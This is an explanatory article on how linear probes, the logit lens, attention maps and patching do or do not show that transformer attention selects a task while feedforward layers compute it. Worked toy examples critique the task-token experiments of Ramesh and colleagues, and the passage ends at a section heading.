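# Linear probes and attention maps as evidence for how transformers select a task and compute it

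## Transformer blocks, probes, attention maps and interventions

A transformer, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and predicts the next one. The same trained weights can translate a sentence, add two numbers or name a capital city, depending on the input. Something inside the network must therefore determine which task the input calls for, and something must compute the output.

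Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks, often argue that a transformer's attention layers pick out the task and its feedforward layers compute the answer. Their evidence is often a linear probe, a simple readout that they apply to the network's internal vectors layer by layer, together with an attention map, which shows how heavily each position in the sequence draws on the others. How far this evidence supports their explanation depends on what the two tools measure, which in turn depends on how a transformer is built.

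A small example helps throughout. Suppose a transformer has learned to complete prompts of two tokens. The first token names a function, `F` or `G`, and the second is a symbol, `m` or `n`. The correct next token is `s` or `t`:

| Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| `F m` | `s` |
| `F n` | `t` |
| `G m` | `t` |
| `G n` | `s` |

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, call a token like `F` a task token, because it only names the function, and a token like `m` a data token, because the function applies to it. Task identity means which function the prompt calls for, here `F` or `G`. Neither token alone determines the answer, because `F` and `m` can each occur with either answer, `s` or `t`.

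### One position through a block

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position instead of overwriting that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream, and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

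In the prompt `F m`, $x_1$ is the vector at the position of `F` and $x_2$ is the vector at the position of `m`. The network makes its prediction at the last position, so $x_2$ is the vector to follow. Before the first block, $x_2$ contains the embedding of `m` and possibly information about its position, but nothing about `F`.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

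$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets the weight with which position $i$ draws on position $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the sum stops at $i$ because a position in a language model cannot draw on later tokens. This operation, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. If the scaled match at the position of `m` is 2 for `F` and 0 for `m` itself, the weights come to 0.88 and 0.12. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and maps the mixture back into the residual stream:

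$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad x'_i = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i$$

In the example, $h_2 = W_O(0.88\,v_1 + 0.12\,v_2)$, so $x'_2$ can contain information about `F` as well as `m`. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately determine what it copies from them.

The feedforward layer comes next:

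$$x''_i = x'_i + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x'_i + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector into a larger space, typically with four times as many dimensions. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately (the original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original dimension. The layer applies the same transformation at every position, using only that position's vector.

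*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) helpfully describes this step in terms of hidden units, or neurons, that each detect a pattern in the input and add a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. Suppose the attention layer has left two numbers in $x'_2$, one equal to 1 for `F` and 0 for `G`, the other equal to 1 for `m` and 0 for `n`. A neuron that adds the two, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU is active only for `F m`. A neuron that subtracts both from 1 and applies ReLU is active only for `G n`. If each neuron, when active, raises the score of `s` above that of `t`, and `t` otherwise has the higher score, the network answers every prompt in the table correctly.

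After the last block, a final matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. (These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mechanistic studies usually fold into the neighbouring matrices.)

### The routing claim

The routing claim is that attention selects the task and feedforward layers compute the selected function. Ramesh and colleagues proposed it for transformers they had trained on prompts with explicit task tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a looser version that covers transformers in general and allows for exceptions. In this version, attention "primarily" routes and combines information across positions, while feedforward layers "often"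 transform features and retrieve facts.

Part of the claim follows from the architecture alone. Only attention moves information between positions. `F` is at the first position and the model outputs the answer at the second, so some attention head must move information about `F` between them.

The other part rests on the feedforward layer being the main nonlinear step within a position. Suppose the attention weights were constants. The output of every head would then be a linear function of the residual stream, and without feedforward layers the final scores at the second position would be a sum of one term that depends on the function and one that depends on the symbol. No such sum can reproduce the table. Write $P_F$ and $P_G$ for the amount by which each function favours `s` over `t`, and $Q_m$ and $Q_n$ for the same amount for each symbol. The two prompts with answer `s` require

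$$P_F + Q_m > 0, \qquad P_G + Q_n > 0$$

and the two with answer `t` require

$$P_F + Q_n < 0, \qquad P_G + Q_m < 0$$

Adding the first pair makes the total of all four quantities positive, but adding the second makes it negative, which is a contradiction. Some nonlinear operation must therefore combine the function with the symbol, as the two neurons described above do.

This makes the routing claim natural but does not prove it, because attention weights depend on the tokens through a softmax, which is nonlinear. Two heads could reproduce the table without a feedforward layer. One head puts its weight on the task token only when the symbol is `m`, and copies across `s` if the task is `F` and `t` if it is `G`. The other does so only when the symbol is `n`, and copies across `t` for `F` and `s` for `G`. When a head is inactive, its weight falls on the data token, from which it copies nothing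 that affects the answer. A transformer could learn this arrangement, the one with neurons, or some mixture, and which it learns is an empirical question.

In the arrangement with neurons, attention only carries the name of the function to the second position, and the feedforward layer selects the row of the table. Attention selects in a stronger sense when a prompt lists several task tokens and the attention weights determine which one applies at a given step.

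### Two readouts that share a name

The term "linear probe" covers two procedures that differ in an important way.

A trained probe is a classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors. They run the model on many prompts, store the vector at a chosen position after a chosen layer, and label each vector with the property of interest. They then fit

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{probe}}\,x + b_{\text{probe}})$$

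to predict the label, and measure accuracy on vectors that they kept out of the fitting. The model's own weights do not change. In the example the label could be task identity and the vector $x_2$. Before the first attention layer such a probe can do no better than chance, because $x_2$ is identical for `F m` and `G m`. If it succeeds after that layer, attention has brought in something that distinguishes the two functions. Researchers say that a property is decodable from a vector when a probe can recover it in this way, whether or not the model makes any use of it.

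Because the probe learns from labels, some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the model's representations. Barez and colleagues recommend controlling for this by fitting the same kind of probe to random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the real one. A linear probe also detects only what a linear map can extract. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual unembedding. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems. In runs where it had not arranged its numbers in a circular pattern, a linear probe on the same internal vectors reached only about 20 per cent, because the vectors held the information in nonlinear form.

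The unembedding readout involves no fitting. It applies the model's own final matrix to a vector $x_\ell$ from an intermediate layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U x_\ell$$

The result is the prediction that the model would make if it skipped all the later layers. The writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 as the logit lens, and that name is still common. In the example, one applies $W_U$ to $x_2$ after each layer and records where `s` first receives the highest score. (A variant called the tuned lens falls between the two procedures, since it fits a correction for each layer before applying $W_U$.)

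The shared label has some basis because, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, one can regard $W_U$ as the weights of a probe whose classes are the vocabulary tokens. Ramesh and colleagues accordingly call their readout a linear probe, with its parameters fixed to those of the unembedding layer. Saurez and colleagues discuss both trained probes and the logit lens under the heading "Linear Probes".

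The two procedures still measure different things. Researchers can train a probe on any property for which they have labels, including task identity. The unembedding readout gives only scores for output tokens, and it works only to the extent that the vector is already in the format that the final matrix handles. A report that "linear probe accuracy rises at layer 5" could therefore mean either that `F` has become distinguishable from `G` or that `s` now scores higher than `t`, and readers can tell which only from the paper's method section.

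### Attention maps

An attention map is the table of weights $A_{ij}$ for one head, usually drawn as a grid of shaded cells with one row for each position. For the prompt `F m`, the first row has a single entry, 1, and the second row has two, 0.88 and 0.12. Researchers often average these tables over many prompts or over the heads of a layer.

The map shows only the weights. For each position $j$, a head adds $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the stream, and the map omits the vector $W_O v_j$. If that vector has length 0.1 for `F` and 2 for `m`, the contribution from `F` has length 0.088 and that from `m` has length 0.24, although the map shows `F` with more than seven times the weight. Ferrando and colleagues describe measures that correct for this by using the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. These measures still don't show what the vector encodes. A head could draw heavily on the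 first position and copy only the fact that some task token is there, which would be the same for `F` and `G`.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers use probes and attention maps to examine an undisturbed run of the model. In an intervention, they alter the run and measure how the output changes.

Ablation replaces the output of a component, such as a head or a feedforward layer, with something uninformative. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, while mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs. The choice has consequences. Averaged over all four prompts in the example, a head's output keeps whatever they have in common and loses whatever distinguishes `F` from `G`, so mean ablation removes task identity fairly cleanly. A vector of zeros may instead be unlike anything that the later layers met in training, a risk that Ferrando and colleagues point out.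 Barez and colleagues score the result as the share of performance that the model loses:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{ablated}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

where $M$ is some measure of performance such as accuracy. In a task with two possible answers, a fall from 100 to 50 per cent gives a necessity of only 0.5, even though the model is now guessing.

Ablation can also target a single direction instead of a whole component. If a trained probe has found a direction $w$ that separates `F` from `G`, one can subtract the part of $x$ that lies along it:

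$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

This procedure, amnesic probing, tests whether the model's behaviour suffers when the information that the probe found is gone.

Patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another input. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Putting the output of a feedforward layer from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from Italy to France.

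For the running example, one would run the model on `G m`, store a vector, insert it at the same place during a run on `F m`, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. Both prompts contain `m`, so any change in the output must come from the function. With $M$ now standing for the score of `t` minus the score of `s`, the usual measure is the fraction of the difference between the two runs that the patch reproduces:

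$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{F m}}{M_{G m} - M_{F m}}$$

If $M$ is −4 for `F m`, +4 for `G m` and +2 after the patch, the recovery is 0.75.

Patching one position at a time can show how task identity moves through the network. Before the relevant heads have used the task token, replacing $x_1$ should switch the answer and replacing $x_2$ should have no effect. After that, the pattern should reverse. Attention moves task identity from the first position to the second at the layer where the effect shifts between them.

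### Present, used, computed here

Three different questions about a piece of information and a layer are easy to confuse: whether the information is present in that layer, whether the model uses it, and whether the model computes it there.

Probes test whether information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues list this and comparing layers among the appropriate uses of probing, but exclude claiming that the model relies on the information a probe finds.

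A probe can show that information is decodable from a model, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Decodability and use can differ widely. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines how a language model represents the expertise it infers in its conversation partner. This attribute is most decodable at layer 8, where intervening on it has no effect on behaviour, and it begins to influence the output only near layer 36. The result comes from a single model and 28 base conversations, so the distance between the layers may well differ elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds the same kind of gap in a probe for truthfulness, and *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) finds it in small models that process nested brackets.

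It is hard to establish whether a layer computes the information, because the residual stream carries each layer's output forward. A vector after layer 5 may contain the answer because layer 5 produced it, or because layer 2 did. Distinguishing these cases requires patching the output of a single component, on prompts chosen so that rival hypotheses predict different results. Patching the stream after layer 5 does not distinguish them, because that vector is the accumulated output of all five layers.

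To test whether a feedforward layer computes the answer, one can patch its output from another run into a run on `F m`, where the correct answer is `s`. If the layer produces the answer, a patch from `F n` should switch the prediction to `t`, while a patch from `G n` should leave it at `s`, which is also the correct answer for `G n`. If the layer only passes on the identity of the function, and a later layer combines it with the symbol, the patch from `F n` should change nothing and the patch from `G n` should switch the prediction to `t`. A layer that only relays an answer from an earlier component would give the same results as one that computes it, so the earlier components must fail this test before one can conclude that the layer computes the answer.

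## The task-token experiment with lookup functions

The most explicit version of the routing claim comes from experiments on small transformers that Ramesh and colleagues trained from scratch on artificial data. They mainly asked whether a network trained on some combinations of functions can carry out combinations that were not in its training data. They first described the work in November 2023 and published a revised version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. Because they generated every prompt, they knew which function each step required, whereas researchers studying a language model trained on ordinary text usually have to infer it.

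### Five functions in sequence

A prompt consists of five task tokens followed by six data tokens from a vocabulary of ten symbols. In most of the experiments, each task token names a bijection, here a lookup table that gives every symbol a replacement and never gives two symbols the same one. The table applies to each data token separately.

Each of the five slots for task tokens has four functions of its own. The identity, which leaves the data unchanged, can appear in any slot, so there are 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 functions. If every function stays in its own slot, there are five choices at each of five slots, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 compositions. Ramesh and colleagues call these in-order. If any function may appear in any slot, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 compositions.

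A smaller version has two functions, four symbols and two data tokens:

| Input symbol | `a` | `b` | `c` | `d` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of `F` | `b` | `c` | `d` | `a` |
| Output of `G` | `d` | `a` | `c` | `b` |

The prompt `F G a c` means applying `F` first and then `G`. `F` turns `a c` into `b d`, and `G` turns `b d` into `a b`. Applying `G` first would give `a d` instead.

In the step-by-step format, the network writes the intermediate result before the final one, so the complete sequence is `F G a c b d a b`. In the direct format, it writes only the final result, so the sequence is `F G a c a b`. In the full experiment, the step-by-step answer has 30 tokens and the direct answer has six. A transformer runs once for each token it produces, so in the step-by-step format each run has to apply only one function to one symbol, and the next step can use the result from the sequence.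 In the direct format, each run has to apply all five functions.

The standard network had 12 layers, with 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of length 120 and 480 hidden units in each feedforward layer. Ramesh and colleagues trained it to predict the next token on 100,000 sequences. To test a composition, they ran the network on 1,000 different inputs and measured what share of the last six tokens it predicted correctly. Random guessing among ten symbols would get 10 per cent of them right on average.

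### From 100 compositions to 3,125

They trained separate networks on different sets of in-order compositions and tested each network on all 3,125:

| Format | Compositions in the training data | Accuracy on all 3,125 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 21, each with at most one function besides the identity | 14% |
| Step-by-step | the same 21, plus 10 random ones | 93% |
| Step-by-step | 25 random | 75% |
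| Step-by-step | 50 random | 98% |
| Step-by-step | 100 random | 100% |
| Direct | 100 random | 9% |
| Direct | 1,000 random | 38% |
| Direct | 2,000 random | 66% |

After training on 100 compositions in the step-by-step format, the network could carry out the other 3,025 almost without error. With five choices per slot, each function occurs in about 20 of the 100 training compositions, so the network had practiced every function many times but had not seen most of the combinations. When it was trained on the 21 compositions in the first row, which also include every function, it scored close to chance on the full set, so practice with single functions was not enough.

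In the direct format, by contrast, the networks seem to have learned little beyond the compositions in their training data. Ramesh and colleagues measured 66 per cent accuracy after training on 2,000 compositions. A network that had memorised those 2,000 and guessed on the remaining 1,125 would score about 68 per cent. For 1,000 compositions, the measured accuracy was 38 per cent, and the same calculation gives 39. The direct networks did better on a mixed task in which one function was a bijection and the other was a permutation, which rearranges the six data tokens without changing any of them. Training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs was enough for 99 per cent accuracy on all 625. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this pairing is easier because bijections act on the value of a token and permutations on its position.

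Ramesh and colleagues explain the difficulty of the direct format by the order of the layers. To apply `G` after `F` in one run, a network needs `G` in a later layer than `F`, and to handle the reverse order as well it needs further copies. A simplified counting argument suggests that the direct format should require about five times as many training compositions for five functions. The measured gap is far larger, since 2,000 compositions in the direct format did not achieve what 100 achieved step by step. The need for copies also does not explain failure on in-order compositions, where each function always comes at the same step. They suggest that training settles on memorisation even though a better solution exists. The counting argument is not evidence for the routing claim, because it assumes that attention identifies the functions and that feedforward layers learn them.

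A comparison with LSTMs is more directly relevant to attention, because LSTMs have none. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. Ramesh and colleagues trained twelve LSTMs of different sizes on 50 compositions in the step-by-step format. Several scored above 99 per cent on those 50, but none exceeded 29 per cent on new ones. When they placed each task token next to the step that needed it and trained on 100 compositions, the best LSTM reached about 88 per cent.

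This fits the idea that much of the difficulty is finding the right task token and that attention solves this problem. However, the two LSTM experiments also differ in the amount of training data, and comparing architectures cannot show which part of a transformer performs which step.

### A lookup table built by hand

Ramesh and colleagues formed their hypothesis about the mechanism by constructing a transformer on paper. They prove in Theorem C.1 that a single-layer transformer can answer every step-by-step prompt with three task tokens and one data token, and the proof in their appendix gives the weights. The same construction works for the two functions above and the prompt `F G a`, for which the network should output `b` and then `a`.

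Each token's vector has one entry for every data token, one entry for every task token, and separate entries that encode the position. The vector $u_a$ has 1 in the entry for `a` and 0 in all the others, and $u_F$ is the corresponding vector for `F`.

The attention layer is a simplified one without a softmax. Its weights depend only on the position codes $p_i$:

$$A_{ij} = p_i \cdot p_j \quad (j \le i), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} V x_j$$

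The matrix $V$ keeps the task entries of a vector and sets everything else to zero. (It is labeled $K$ in the proof, although it serves as a value matrix.) The position codes repeat with a period equal to the number of task tokens. In this example, positions 1 and 3 share one code, positions 2 and 4 share another, and the two codes are orthogonal. For three task tokens the period is three, as the matrices in the theorem require, although the text of the proof gives an offset of four.

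Position 3 contains `a`. Its attention weight is 1 on position 1, which contains `F`, 0 on position 2, and 1 on itself. It copies $u_F$ from position 1. It copies nothing from itself, because $V$ removes the data entries. The residual stream at position 3 then contains $u_a + u_F$, which identifies both the function and the symbol.

The feedforward layer has one hidden unit for every pair of a function $f$ and a symbol $v$, which makes eight in this example. If $z$ is the vector that enters the layer, the unit for $f$ and $v$ has the activation

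$$r_{f,v} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(z_v - \sum_{g \neq f} z_g\Big)$$

where $g$ runs over the other task tokens. For $z = u_a + u_F$ the units behave as follows:

| Hidden unit | Data entry | Other task tokens | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| `F` with `a` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `F` with `b`, `c` or `d` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `G` with `a` | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| `G` with `b`, `c` or `d` | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Only the unit for `F` with `a` is active. The second feedforward matrix makes each unit add the right answer and subtract its own inputs, so this unit contributes $u_b - u_a - u_F$. The stream becomes

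$$(u_a + u_F) + (u_b - u_a - u_F) = u_b$$

and the unembedding gives `b` the highest score. The network appends `b` at position 4 and runs again. Position 4 shares its code with position 2, so attention now copies $u_G$. The unit for `G` with `b` becomes active and the output is `a`.

Attention in this construction selects a slot by position alone, so its weights would be the same if the prompt began with `G` instead of `F`. The copied vector encodes the function's identity, which the feedforward layer uses to find the right entry in the lookup table.

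At full size there are 21 functions and ten symbols, so the construction needs 210 hidden units. The one-layer networks that Ramesh and colleagues trained needed about 500 before they performed well, and the researchers conjecture that the extra units make training easier. The comparison is rough because they varied the vector length and always set the number of hidden units to four times that length, so a network that was too small could have lacked either hidden units or room in the residual stream.

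For the direct format, they stack three such layers, one for each function in a shortened prompt. Each layer uses a different part of the position code to fetch the next task token, and all three contain the same lookup table.

In a later construction, attention separates the task from the data, but a different component, called a gate, selects the task. The construction uses a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each position's vector to one or a few of them. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* that one such layer can answer questions about facts expressed in fixed sentence templates, such as "Paris is in France". One attention head produces a vector that depends only on the template and how much of it the model has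 read, and a second head produces a vector that depends only on the subject, here Paris. The gate uses the template to choose an expert for that relation, and the expert looks up the answer.

Both results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In experiments on synthetic facts, Nandakumar and colleagues found a much clearer match between tasks and experts when they added a training objective that rewarded that match than when they used standard objectives alone.

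### Three observations on trained networks

Ramesh and colleagues checked whether their trained networks resembled the construction by measuring accuracy with the unembedding readout (their "linear probe"), plotting an attention map and comparing the token embeddings.

They applied the readout after every attention layer and every feedforward layer and checked whether the correct next token received the highest score. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs for each of 200 compositions. In a 12-layer network trained on 100 random compositions, accuracy rose sharply after the feedforward layers near the end and rarely rose after an attention layer. They repeated the measurement on networks of 15 different depths, from one layer to 60. In the one-layer network, accuracy did not rise after the attention layer but jumped after the feedforward layer, so they concluded that the feedforward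 layer computes the entire function.

The construction predicts this pattern. After attention, the stream contains $u_a + u_F$, so the readout scores `a` and `F` highest. The correct answer `b` scores highest only after the feedforward layer. However, the readout does not test for task identity, and the same jump in `b`'s score could occur if the feedforward layer only translated an answer into output form.

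The published account is inconsistent about which layers precede the sharp increase in accuracy. In the caption to the figure comparing the fifteen depths, Ramesh and colleagues write that the increase comes after an attention layer in all of the networks. In the text beside it, they write that it comes right after the feedforward layers. The text agrees with their main figure and with their description of the one-layer network, so the caption is probably wrong. It may be left over from the 2023 version, *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, in which Ramesh, Khona and colleagues concluded from linear probing that the attention layers in the latter half of the network were critical to composition. The revision still gives attention an important role but attributes the computation of the function to the feedforward layers.

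The attention map comes from a one-layer network, because Ramesh and colleagues found the maps of a 12-layer network hard to interpret. They kept the five task tokens fixed, varied the data tokens and averaged the attention weights over 1,000 inputs. At every step, the weight fell on the task token for the current function and the data token to which that function applies. Changing the task tokens left the maps identical. This agrees with the construction, in which attention selects a slot by its position. It also means that such a map does not show which function the prompt names.

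The embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, also resemble the construction. The vectors for task tokens are roughly at right angles to those for data tokens, so when one of each is added, both can be recovered from the sum. The vectors for task tokens are not all at right angles to one another. In networks trained only on in-order compositions, functions from the same slot had related vectors, and the five tokens for the identity were also exceptions to the general pattern.

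### Differences between the construction and the trained networks

The hand-built network has one data token, but the trained networks have six, so their attention must fetch a data token as well as the task token. A transformer predicts each token at the position just before it, so the trained network produces the first symbol of its answer at the position of the sixth data token. That symbol depends on the first data token, five positions back, and every later symbol is also produced five positions after the one it depends on. The attention map shows weight on both the task token and the data token.

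The lookup table described above would not work in this setting. The stream at the answer position would contain the function's name, the symbol that attention fetched and the irrelevant symbol that was there from the start, so two hidden units would become active instead of one. A trained network has to keep the two symbols apart, for example by storing the fetched one in a different set of dimensions. Ramesh and colleagues note that their proof extends to several data tokens, and the problem looks solvable. But the simple picture, in which attention brings the task name to a position that already holds the right data token, does not describe the networks they trained.

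A larger discrepancy appears when a function moves to a slot where it never occurred in training. The construction still works, because a function has the same hidden units wherever its token appears. A network trained on 100 in-order compositions scored between 10 and 13 per cent on prompts with displaced functions. It scored 13 per cent even when every other function in the prompt was the identity, so that nothing had to be combined. The main readout result came from the same kind of network with the same training data.

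The network's lookup must therefore depend somehow on the slot. The network may have learned hidden units that respond to a function, a symbol and a step together, or attention may copy a task token properly only from the slot where that token usually appears. More varied training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. When Ramesh and colleagues added 100 out-of-order compositions to a training set of base and in-order ones, accuracy on prompts with five non-identity functions ranged from 68 per cent with one displaced function to 48 per cent with five.

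Accuracy on new in-order compositions is thus weaker evidence for the construction than it first appears, because a network with a separate lookup table for each slot would pass that test just as well as one with a single shared table. Both fit the routing claim, but only the shared table matches Theorem C.1.

The choice of functions also favours the claim. A bijection changes each symbol separately, so a feedforward layer can perform it, but a permutation moves symbols between positions, which only attention can do. For a permutation, attention would have to either read a different data token depending on the function, in which case it would do most of the computing, or collect all six data tokens and leave the choice to the feedforward layer. Ramesh and colleagues analysed the mechanism only for bijections in the step-by-step format, not for permutations or the direct format.

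The evidence also differs by depth. For one-layer networks, both a readout and an attention map fit the claim, but for the 12-layer network there is only a readout. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that deeper networks use a related mechanism, in which different layers implement different functions and the attention heads in each layer check whether the prompt calls for one of that layer's functions and, if so, pass the data to the feedforward layer that implements it. In the one-layer construction, by contrast, attention copies the same kind of information whichever function the prompt names.

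### The missing patching test

Ramesh and colleagues report no patching and no ablation of individual components. Their evidence for the proposed mechanism consists of observations on undisturbed networks and a proof that it could work.

The natural test is to take the output of attention from a prompt that names `F`, insert it into a run on a prompt that names `G`, and check whether the answer changes to that of `F`. This test is uninformative if the two prompts have the same data tokens, the network has one layer, and the entire attention output at the answer position is replaced. The vectors at that position are identical in the two runs until attention adds its output, so replacing the output makes the rest of the run identical to the run that named `F`. The answer must then change to that of `F`, whether or not the routing claim is true.

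A better version changes the data as well and patches only what comes from the task token. Let one prompt name `G` and apply it to `a`, and let the other name `F` and apply it to `b`. If the task token stands at position 1 and the network answers at position $i$, the heads together add the following contribution from the task token:

$$c_i = \sum_{\text{heads}} A_{i1} W_O v_1$$

One would subtract this contribution in the run on `G` and `a`, add the corresponding one from the run on `F` and `b`, and leave everything else alone:

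$$x'_i \;\longrightarrow\; x'_i - c_i^{(G,a)} + c_i^{(F,b)}$$

In the small example, the lookup tables for `F` and `G` give a different answer for each outcome:

| Answer after the patch | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| `b`, which is `F` applied to `a` | The patched vector carries the identity of the function, and a later step applies it to the symbol in the prompt |
| `c`, which is `F` applied to `b` | The patched vector already carries the answer from the other prompt |
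| `d`, which is `G` applied to `a` | The network does not rely on this vector for task identity |

In a one-layer network, only the feedforward layer comes after attention, so the answer `b` would support both halves of the routing claim. The answer `c` would suggest that the heads do the computing themselves, by varying their attention weights with the data. The averaged attention map does not rule this out, because weights that switch between the task token and the data token from one input to the next also average to some weight on each.

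The third outcome could not occur in a one-layer network that answers correctly, because attention can get the function's name only from the task token. It could occur in a 12-layer network, where earlier layers may already have copied the name elsewhere.

A simpler check for the one-layer network would be to fix every attention weight at its average over many inputs. If accuracy stayed near 100 per cent, the feedforward layer would have to perform the nonlinear step that a lookup requires.

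The same patch would be more informative in the 12-layer network, where researchers could apply it one layer at a time. If different layers implement different functions, as Ramesh and colleagues suspect, the layer at which the patch changes the answer should depend on which functions the two prompts name. If attention instead copies the function's name across at one layer and later layers use it, the change should occur at the same layer for every pair of functions.

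## What a rise in probe accuracy after a feedforward layer shows

Without a patching test, the claim that feedforward layers compute the function rests mainly on a jump in accuracy. When Ramesh and colleagues applied the unembedding readout after every layer, the correct answer usually became the top prediction after a feedforward layer. In some networks, such a jump provably shows where the answer is computed, but in others it appears even though an earlier layer has already computed the answer.

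### Identity and swap

The smallest useful case has two functions and two symbols. The identity `I` leaves a symbol unchanged, and the swap `S` exchanges `a` and `b`:

| Input symbol | `a` | `b` |
|---|---|---|
| Output of `I` | `a` | `b` |
| Output of `S` | `b` | `a` |

Suppose attention copies a fixed vector for the function to the answer position, where it joins the vector for the symbol. For any linear readout, trained or not, the score of `a` minus the score of `b` is then a sum of one term for the function $f$ and one for the symbol $d$:

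$$s(f,d) = \alpha(f) + \beta(d)$$

The table has the same pattern as the earlier one for `F` and `G`, and the proof given there shows that no such sum can reproduce it. At least one answer must therefore be wrong, but three can be right. With $\alpha(I)=0$, $\alpha(S)=-2$, $\beta(a)=1$ and $\beta(b)=-1$, only the answer to `S b` is wrong. If the four prompts are equally common, a linear readout can therefore reach at most 75 per cent. (Layer normalisation divides the vector by its size, which cannot change which score is higher unless the readout adds a constant afterwards.)

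If accuracy rises to 100 per cent after the next feedforward layer, that layer must have combined the function with the symbol.

The feedforward layer puts the answer in a form that a linear probe can read. The sum of the two vectors already determines the answer before this layer, so a probe with its own hidden layer could score 100 per cent there by doing the lookup itself.

The ceiling also depends on the functions. If we replace the swap with a function `C` that turns both symbols into `a`, keep the other values and set $\alpha(C)=2$, we get four correct answers. A linear readout could then succeed before any feedforward layer. The proof requires functions whose effect reverses from one symbol to another, as the swap's does.

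### When attention does part of the computing

The ceiling assumes that attention adds the same vector for a function whatever the symbol is. Real attention weights can vary with both. Let $A(f,d)$ be the weight that a single head puts on the task token, with the rest on the data token. The score becomes

$$s(f,d) = A(f,d)\,p(f) + \big(1 - A(f,d)\big)\,q(d) + r(d)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the effects of what the head copies from the two tokens, and $r$ is the effect of what was already in the stream.

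If the weight depends only on the symbol, the ceiling remains. For a given symbol, the scores under `I` and `S` differ by $A(d)\,[p(I)-p(S)]$. This difference would have to be positive for `a` and negative for `b`, but the weight $A(d)$ is never negative, so the difference cannot change sign between the two symbols. A second head removes this limit, as in the two-head arrangement for `F` and `G`.

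One head is enough if its weight depends on the function as well. Take $p = 1$ for both functions, $q = 0$ and $r = -0.5$:

| Prompt | Weight on the task token | Score of `a` minus score of `b` | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `I a` | 0.9 | 0.4 | `a` |
| `I b` | 0.1 | −0.4 | `b` |
| `S a` | 0.1 | −0.4 | `b` |
| `S b` | 0.9 | 0.4 | `a` |

This head copies the same thing from both task tokens, and the answer depends only on how much it copies. The weight on the task token averages 0.5 over the two symbols for either function, so an averaged attention map would look identical for `I` and `S`.

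One can train a probe to predict the answer (not the task) from the vector between the attention layer and the feedforward layer. If the probe's accuracy is above 75 per cent, attention has already done some of the combining.

### A finished answer in another format

The unembedding readout cannot replace that probe, because the readout works only when the answer is stored in the format of the final layer. Suppose attention has already found the answer and stored it in the first of two dimensions. The vector is $(y, 0)$, with $y = 1$ for `a` and $y = -1$ for `b`. If the unembedding matrix uses only the second dimension, it gives both answers the same score, and the readout does no better than chance. A trained probe that uses the first dimension is 100 per cent accurate.

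Now let the feedforward layer have two neurons that together compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) = x_1$$

and add the result to the second dimension. The vector changes from $(y,0)$ to $(y,y)$, and the readout jumps to 100 per cent. The layer has only copied a finished answer into a direction at right angles to the old one.

| What the feedforward layer does | Unembedding readout, before and after | Trained probe for the answer, before and after |
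|---|---|---|
| Combines function and symbol | at most 75%, then 100% | at most 75%, then 100% |
| Translates a finished answer | 50%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% |

Only the last column separates the two cases reliably, and Ramesh and colleagues reported the kind of measurement in the middle one.

### The tuned lens

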